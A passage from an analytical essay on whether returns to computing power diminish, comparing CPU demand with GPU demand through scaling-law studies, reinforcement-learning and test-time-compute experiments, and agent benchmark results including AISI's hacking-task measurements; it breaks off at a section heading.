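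Amazon said in its 2023 letter to shareholders that the year had begun with "substantial cost optimization" by customers in an uncertain economy. AWS itself had prompted much of it by helping them use its services more efficiently. By early 2024, customers were doing less cost optimization and returning to projects they had put on hold, according to Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's finance chief, quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Gains After Robust Sales, Strong Profit Outlook*.

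If a company cuts its bill by giving up CPUs and its website runs as well as before, those CPUs were worth almost nothing to it. The slowdown is what we would expect if many customers did this. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers can also save money by moving to cheaper chips or deleting old files, neither of which is much evidence of what another CPU is worth. A company short of money may also give up capacity it would have liked to keep.

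AWS's sales never fell. Even when growth was slowest, they were 12% higher than a year before, presumably because new customers and new applications outweighed the cuts. Amazon reported that growth was back to 19% in the fourth quarter of 2024, but AWS's sales also include storage, databases and AI services, so the recovery can't be attributed to CPUs.

American buyers bought more than 6.5 million servers in 2022, according to the laboratory's 2024 figures, and 5.9 million in 2024, according to its 2026 figures. Sales of GPU servers were rising over this period, so the overall drop of about a tenth suggests that purchases of ordinary servers fell by more than that. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different editions of the same sales data, and later editions sometimes revise earlier years.

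The episode also lacks a comparison group. To show that GPU buyers behave differently, we would want to see AI developers keep all their GPUs under the same financial pressure. A start-up that can't raise its next funding round will presumably give up GPUs too, however much they would have improved its model.

### The line runs between kinds of work

Some of the oldest uses of CPUs have the "always returns" that Conrad attributes to AI. A weather service makes a forecast by dividing the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculating the temperature, pressure and wind in each box at short time steps. Halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the forecast takes about eight times as much computation. In return, it can represent hills and storms that the coarser grid missed. The service could repeat this many times before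 it ran out of detail to add.

Banks estimate the value of complicated financial contracts by simulating thousands of random price paths and averaging the results. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so four times the computation halves it. Film studios get the same reduction in graininess when they render images by tracing random rays of light. Both follow the error curve from the discussion of scaling laws, E + a·C^(−α), with α equal to 1/2, so error falls far faster than on the AI curve, where α is 0.05.

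Yet studios and banks do eventually stop adding compute. Once an audience can't see the grain in an image, tracing more rays makes no visible difference. A bank gains little from shrinking its random error far below the errors in its assumptions about the market, which more simulation can't reduce. And if a bank's revenue rose in proportion to the fall in random error, its demand for compute would have the elasticity of two-thirds worked out earlier, so it would spend less on simulations when compute got cheaper.

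Websites can also do this kind of work. A search engine could examine more candidate pages for every query, or rank them with a more elaborate formula, and return somewhat better results. The limit is how long a user will wait and how much the improvement is worth. A payslip is an unusually favourable example for Conrad because it is either right or wrong.

Cryptocurrency mining is an even purer case of returns that never reach zero. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips, rather than CPUs or GPUs, to generate codes until one meets a condition set by the network, and whoever finds it collects a reward. Shehabi and colleagues explain that the chips run continuously at full capacity and that a miner's share of the rewards depends on its share of the total calculation. One more chip always raises a miner's expected reward, but mostly by reducing other miners' rewards, as in the earlier example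 of two labs dividing a market. Miners still have to stop buying when the expected reward no longer covers the cost of the chip and its electricity.

Demand for GPUs can also level off when a company runs a fixed model for a fixed number of users. Smith and colleagues have lowered their estimate of how busy such GPUs are. In 2024 they assumed that AI servers used for inference ran at 40% of their maximum computing rate on average over a year. Several industry experts then told them that the true figure was much lower, because operators install enough servers to handle peak use. Their new report uses the same utilisation for inference servers as for ordinary servers in companies' own data centres, rising gradually to 20% by 2030. For training, it still uses 80%.

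Smith and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure rests on much measured data. They also define utilisation by how intensely a server calculates, so a GPU can show low utilisation while answering questions if it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. If the experts are broadly right, though, utilisation differs most between training and inference, both of which use GPUs. Smith and colleagues estimate that training accounted for only about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024, and expect its share to fall to roughly 20% by 2030.

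Idle inference GPUs are also a problem for the claim that every added GPU brings in revenue, because a GPU earns nothing while idle, whatever the scaling laws imply. If longer reasoning always improved answers enough for customers to pay for it, a company could give every question more compute when demand is low, at little cost beyond electricity. It could also train models on the spare machines, much as Google fills its idle CPUs with batch jobs. These uses may be hard in practice, since users dislike waiting and a cluster built for inference may lack the fast connections that large training runs need.

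### CPUs for AI

AI also increases the demand for CPUs. Every GPU server contains CPUs that manage its work, and smaller models can run on servers without GPUs. AI agents add to this demand because the programs they write and test, and the databases they search, usually run on CPUs.

Each attempt an agent makes at a task takes CPU time as well as GPU time. If more attempts improve the agent's results, the company that runs it can use more CPUs for the same reason it can use more GPUs, and Conrad's contrast between the two chips does not hold for that work. When an agent visits other companies' websites, it adds to their traffic. Those companies then need more CPUs than their human visitors alone would require, but they still have no use for CPUs beyond that higher level.

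Smith and colleagues used sales forecasts available in November 2025 to project American server shipments. They expect 9.1 million in 2028, about 20% more than the laboratory had projected a year earlier, and 10.6 million in 2030. Excluding servers with GPUs or other accelerators, shipments rise from about 4.4 million in 2024 to 6.2 million in 2030, or by roughly 40%. Some of these CPU-only servers will be configured for AI, and others will serve new customers or replace old machines, so shipments could grow this much even if a payroll firm bought no additional CPUs.

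## Training experiments: how model quality rises with compute

Conrad's claim that returns to training compute shrink but stay above zero rests on scaling laws. To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes or on different amounts of text, record each model's error, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve holds for larger models, a developer can estimate how good one will be before training it.

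Researchers usually measure a model's error by its loss. At each point in a text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. When they divided compute well between model size and text, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 3.4%. They saw no sign that the trend was ending, though they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Returns diminished much faster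 if only the model or only the text grew.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that model size and text should grow by the same factor. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which reduced the size of the adjustments to the model at a pace suited to one fixed amount of text. A model measured partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than if the schedule had been set to end there.

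Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model's size. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of the text, and larger ones used up the compute before they had trained on enough text.

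DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, trained on far less text. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The return on compute therefore depends a good deal on how the developer divides it between model size and training text.

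### The formula at larger budgets

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Some of E is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could reasonably follow "For dinner we had", and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

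For Chinchilla, A/N^α is 0.083 and B/D^β is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The predicted loss then falls to 1.86. With a hundred times the compute, it falls to 1.81.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of the published charts and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting, and their paper had also rounded β too much. The new constants were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann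 and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The original constants had implied about 70.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

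By the corrected fit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035. The first increase takes nine extra Chinchilla budgets and the second takes ninety, so each unit of compute in the second lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much. The return is still above zero, as Conrad said, and would be at any budget, but a developer can't determine from the formula whether a reduction of 0.035 justifies ninety more budgets.

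The fits also give different estimates of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor, E, with the original constants and 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. E is an extrapolation, because no experiment has come close to it.

The exponent of 0.05 in the earlier illustration comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve with no floor. Subtracting the floor, E, leaves a loss that falls faster with compute. Under the corrected fit, halving this remaining loss takes about 50 times as much compute, whereas an exponent of 0.05 would require a million times as much. If revenue followed a power law with b = 1/2, it would then have to rise about sevenfold for each halving, rather than a thousandfold.

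Developers care most about predictions for models larger than any used to fit the scaling law, but these predictions are also the least certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description because different experiments give different slopes. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting procedure can change the conclusions significantly. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a revised one on a large collection of training runs. When fitted to the full collection, the two formulas were about equally accurate at predicting models far from those used in the fit. When fitted to only an L-shaped part of the collection, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of the revised one.

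### What can stop the curve

The calculation above assumes that the supply of text grows with the model. If a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892 by the corrected formula. That is slightly worse than what a developer with enough text would get from a hundredfold budget. More GPUs would still lower the loss a little, but they could not make up for the missing text.

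The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so training with 100 times as much compute requires ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. Their experiments mostly used each piece of text no more than once, so they do not show how much a developer can gain by repeating text.

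SemiAnalysis argues that good data is not finite, because people will produce more if developers pay enough. It reports that three suppliers of human-made data and practice tasks, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annualised revenue of at least $1 billion. Their products are mainly useful for the later stages of training, and paying people to write trillions of tokens would be very expensive. If developers have to buy data along with GPUs, part of the return that Conrad credits to the GPU comes from the data.

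A single training run can also use only a limited number of chips efficiently. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the parameters once. More chips can process a larger batch, but the steps still have to run one after another. Above a certain batch size, extra text barely changes the adjustment, so it saves few steps. Kaplan and colleagues estimated this critical batch size at 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train. By their formula, it rises by about 65% when the loss falls by 10%, so better models can use more chips at once.

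Practical problems also limit the size of a single training run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. He said that another tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance, the ability to keep a run going when machines fail. If a company has more GPUs than it can use in one run, it can still use the rest for experiments or customers.

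A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar amounts of compute differ widely in how well they reason and follow instructions, partly because developers handle the later stages of training differently. The best performance possible with a given amount of compute is much more predictable.

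A model can score as well as its training compute predicts and still disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did after OpenAI released it in early 2025. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, matched or exceeded this trend. Yet Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

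OpenAI also charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token. Lockwood thinks the higher price probably reflects the model's size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore often train a smaller model on much more text than the ratio recommends.

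### Reinforcement learning

Learning to predict text, called pre-training, is now only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the pass rate rises with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and, every 100 steps, had the model attempt each of them 16 times. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

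R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have different meanings in the Chinchilla formula.) In some of the 16,000-hour runs B was about 2, which means the model achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

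The formula has a built-in ceiling, so a good fit to a short run would be weak evidence that one exists. Khatri and colleagues therefore also tested its predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. The fitted curve closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The estimated ceiling for their best method was a 61% pass rate, so the curve was levelling off with many problems still unsolved.

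That ceiling is specific to one model and one training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Because the researchers added compute by repeating the same problems, a larger supply of problems might have raised the ceiling further. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists data and the quality of answer-checking among the factors that can change the ceiling, and treats others, such as the order of the problems, mainly as ways to reach it sooner.

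*Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) makes the ceiling look less certain. It reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that performance on new tasks also improved smoothly. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, but Meta's charts showed no sign of it levelling off below that.

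*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so only a very long run can reveal where the ceiling is.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and both matched almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. This is a short test, and the log-linear run might have flattened later. But a developer can't assume every run will keep improving, or predict from its early stages which ones will.

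Shen and colleagues also found that pre-training and reinforcement learning each increase the benefit of the other. They used chess because they could control the training data and check every move. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, were pre-trained on human games and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A language model trained on mathematical text also improved faster under reinforcement learning after longer pre-training. The ceiling for one model therefore need not limit a developer's total demand for compute, because the developer can raise the ceiling by using more compute and data to pre-train a better model.

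Some of the gain from reinforcement learning is in reliability. Cheng and colleagues let models attempt each problem 1,024 times. On mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised success on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once. The original model could already solve many of these problems with enough attempts. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

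### Compute for experiments

AI developers use GPUs for experiments as well as for final training runs and serving customers. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. To separate experiments from final runs, it estimated the cost of training the model versions that OpenAI released or published between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and compared this with reported compute spending. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

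According to Epoch AI, by 2025 OpenAI was using about as much compute for inference as for research and development, including final training runs. Its total compute had grown from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million, so compute for research and development probably at least doubled, even though its share of the total fell.

Experiments help a developer choose a method for a larger run, but they don't directly improve the model that customers use. Small experiments can also mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones. For example, training with small batches gave faster early progress but a lower ceiling on performance. Developers therefore have a reason to run big experiments as well as many small ones. In that study, the 100,000-GPU-hour run accounted for at most a quarter of all the GPU-hours.

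Experiments can run side by side, so the limits on spreading one run over more chips matter less. But experiments use GPUs less efficiently, because the chips often sit idle between runs, after failed jobs, or while researchers look for bugs. Their return is also harder to measure, since it depends on what researchers learn and how often they can reuse it. Scaling laws therefore describe only a small part of what a lab like OpenAI does with its research GPUs.

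### Whether better algorithms reduce the need for GPUs

If a new method reaches the same quality with a tenth of the compute, 90% of the old method's compute was waste. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, the AI researcher Andrew Trask argues that people forecasting GPU demand treat this waste as a permanent need. New software can spread in a day, so he thinks demand could collapse much faster than anyone can adjust plans for data centres.

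Trask estimates that several possible savings, multiplied together, could reduce compute use by a factor of 140,000 to more than 5 billion. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token, while many newer models use only some of theirs. Using a much smaller share could, by his estimate, save another factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Smaller models could save a factor of 10 to 40. If developers could also add knowledge to a model without retraining it, they could avoid nearly all training, which he estimates uses five-sevenths of leading labs' compute.

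The largest factor comes from the number of books and pages in libraries, and Trask calls his estimates crude. His five-sevenths also appears to include experiments, which a company would still have to run to find better methods. The old method's compute also looks like waste only in hindsight, because the developer may have had to use much of it to discover the new method.

More importantly, a developer can use a more efficient method to train a better model for the same money. A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times the budget, which would take a developer at Chinchilla's scale from a loss of 1.974 to 1.921 if it had the extra text. This argument is weaker for gains as large as those Trask expects. A developer that used a millionfold gain for pre-training would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, and its loss would be within 0.02 of the floor. It would then have little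 reason to spend more on pre-training, though it might still want GPUs for other things.

Trask takes GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI has begun to put efficiency ahead of scale, because OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) agrees that the final training run was probably smaller, but attributes this instead to new reinforcement-learning techniques that made post-training (everything after pre-training) much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, the old approach spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training gave equal performance.

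Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could have spent more on GPT-5's final run, but it lacked the time, data and experimental results to scale up post-training before competitors pulled ahead. Post-training was also cheap, mainly because it started at a small scale. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take up much of the training budget.

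In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute in their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of those largest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rival models. A forecast of GPU demand based only on the final runs of leading models would have greatly underestimated its growth.

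Meta made a similar choice in 2026. It reported that its new pre-training method could match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It described Muse Spark as the first step in scaling up, said that larger models were in development, and was investing in a new data centre, Hyperion. Meta has an interest in presenting its spending as worthwhile, but neither it nor OpenAI treated greater efficiency as a reason to buy fewer GPUs. Both could draw on money from outside their AI sales, Meta from advertising and OpenAI from investors, so their spending doesn't establish that the extra compute paid for itself.

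## Inference experiments: how answers improve with more compute per question

Conrad claimed that returns to test-time compute, the extra compute a model spends on one question, also shrink but stay above zero. Researchers test this by fixing the model, varying the compute it may use per question, and recording how often it succeeds. The gain depends on the method, and especially on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

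### Longer reasoning and voting

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model write more intermediate steps before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, but it uses the tokens it has already written to predict the next one. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write down 340 and 68 and add them, instead of producing 408 in one step. Writing ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much compute.

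OpenAI trained o1, announced in 2024, to reason at length in this way. The announcement included a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, or roughly 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy could not rise by another 30 points with the next tenfold increase, because it was already within about 20 points of 100%.

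OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so the chart shows relative but not absolute amounts of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that charts with a logarithmic compute axis can be highly misleading. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, although each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

A company can also run the model on the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose 40% of attempts give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other answers. The most common answer among 100 attempts is then right about 89% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

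If the right answer appears in only 30% of attempts and one wrong answer appears in 40%, voting lowers accuracy. The right answer then wins a vote among 100 attempts only about 11% of the time, and almost never wins among 1,000. More attempts make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

Voting can be faster than longer reasoning because the attempts can run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two methods on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. A customer who wants an answer sooner may therefore use more GPUs even if the answer is no more accurate.

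### Repeated attempts with a checker

Programs can check some kinds of answers. Tests can check code, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem and a checker can identify the successful ones, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten attempts therefore solve the problem about 40% of the time, and 100 attempts solve it more than 99% of the time.

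If a problem is still unsolved after 99 attempts, the hundredth has the same 5% chance of success as the first. If attempts stop at the first success, each success takes 20 attempts on average, whatever the limit on attempts per problem. A buyer who values the solution at more than the cost of 20 attempts should therefore keep trying until one succeeds. Further attempts are then worth nothing, just as another CPU is worth nothing once the payslip has loaded.

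Returns diminish over a set of problems because the model solves the easy ones first. Suppose the chance of success per attempt varies from one in ten to one in ten thousand, with equally many problems in each tenfold range. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves about as many new problems as the previous one, until few are left.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of programming and mathematics problems a model solves changes with the number of attempts. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues from open-source software projects. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the Pythia models, which had been trained on less code, solved none of a set of contest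 programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Repeated attempts with a cheaper model can also reduce a customer's bill. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues. A single attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a final answer can be chosen without a checker. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the competition mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. To choose among the attempts, the researchers tried voting and a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts used a hundred times as much compute but raised the accuracy of the best of these methods from 40.5% to only 41.4%.

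Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose one passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are right, about 84% of the answers that pass are right. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, that share falls to about 9%, and making more attempts doesn't raise it. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. They also examined 122 contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions known to be correct.

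### Tree search and teams

A checker that judges each step saves much more compute than one that judges only the final answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 74% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about 5% of the time, so a success takes about 20 attempts, or 200 steps. If a perfect checker catches each error immediately, the model can retry only the step that failed and needs about 13.5 steps in total.

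Tree search works on this principle with an imperfect checker. In one version, the model writes 16 possible first steps, a scoring model keeps the four it rates highest, and the original model continues each of those in four ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with independent attempts on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of PaLM 2, a Google model. Tree search was clearly better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the budget rose towards 256 attempts per problem. On easy problems, more search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that the scoring model rated too highly, including some that ended in repetitive, empty steps. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress.

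They also trained a model to revise its own answers. Revision helped most on easy problems, where the first answer was usually close, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers had to select among the versions afterwards. They could do better with 64 attempts than with 256 independent ones by choosing the mix of revisions and fresh attempts according to each problem's difficulty. But estimating that difficulty took 2,048 attempts per problem, which they did not include in the 64.

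Teams of agents divide the work among several models, or several copies of one, so that one agent may write a program while another reviews it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested this on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. A single agent that revised its code in response to feedback solved 58% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens per task, 93% with 5,000 and 98% with 20,000. The success rates for reasoning without feedback and for picking the best of several attempts both levelled off well below 100%. A pair of agents, one proposing and one reviewing, did about as well as the single agent with feedback. A small advantage for the pair would be hard to detect with so few tasks, but the feedback clearly mattered more than the second agent.

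*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that extra compute works best when the attempts differ from one another and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them.

### Agents with budgets of millions of tokens

An agent that writes and runs programs gets feedback as it works, so it can use far more compute than a model that only writes an answer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this on hacking tasks in which the agent must find a hidden code that a program can check. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reported that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models tested solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher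 limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI and its partner, the testing company Irregular, also calculated the cost per success. As the token limit rises, this cost falls at first, because very short runs rarely succeed, then rises as most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and about 167 million at the higher. A buyer with many similar tasks to choose from would prefer the lower limit, but one who needs a particular task done might pay for the higher.

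In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to other kinds of work. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the highest in common use. It also compares one long run with ten short runs that use the same total number of tokens.

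| Benchmark | Token limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
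| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench scores stayed flat across a 600-fold increase in tokens, while TerminalBench scores were still improving at the limit for all six models. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

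These gains overstate what a user who can't check the answers would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify it. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The advantage of ten short runs also depends on someone picking out the successful one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but someone who could do that would usually know the answer already. Without that feedback, resubmission added 9.3 points.

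Many runs also stopped long before using up their tokens. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More GPUs would not have helped those runs unless the model had a way to find new ideas.

When tasks supply feedback, extra compute can let models complete much longer ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, increased that length about sevenfold, from about two hours to about 14.

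If customers paid in proportion to the human hours saved, the value of compute would follow the power law from the economic theory, with b at about 0.65. The price elasticity of demand would then be about 2.9, so spending would rise steeply as tokens got cheaper, provided customers had enough long tasks to give the agents. But this estimate of b comes from only two data points, on tasks that a program can check, and AISI didn't measure what anyone would pay.

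Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested whether long runs beat repeated shorter ones. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per problem on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes into a small space. A program scored every solution. Because the problems had different scoring scales, they converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A difference of 400 points means the higher-rated side wins ten times for every loss.

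Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Each of 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats one more attempt ten times out of 11. At small budgets, several agents improved faster than this because they built on their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four agents were improving more slowly than repeated attempts would have. On one packing puzzle, splitting the tokens among three separate sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, a lead that means it would give the better solution about 82% of the time.

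All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, as Conrad would expect. But Elo ratings are based only on which solution is better, not on how much better it is. Liu and colleagues mention a puzzle about packing 26 circles into a square, in which raising the score from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. A chip designer might pay well for a 0.04% improvement, but most customers would not notice it.

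### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

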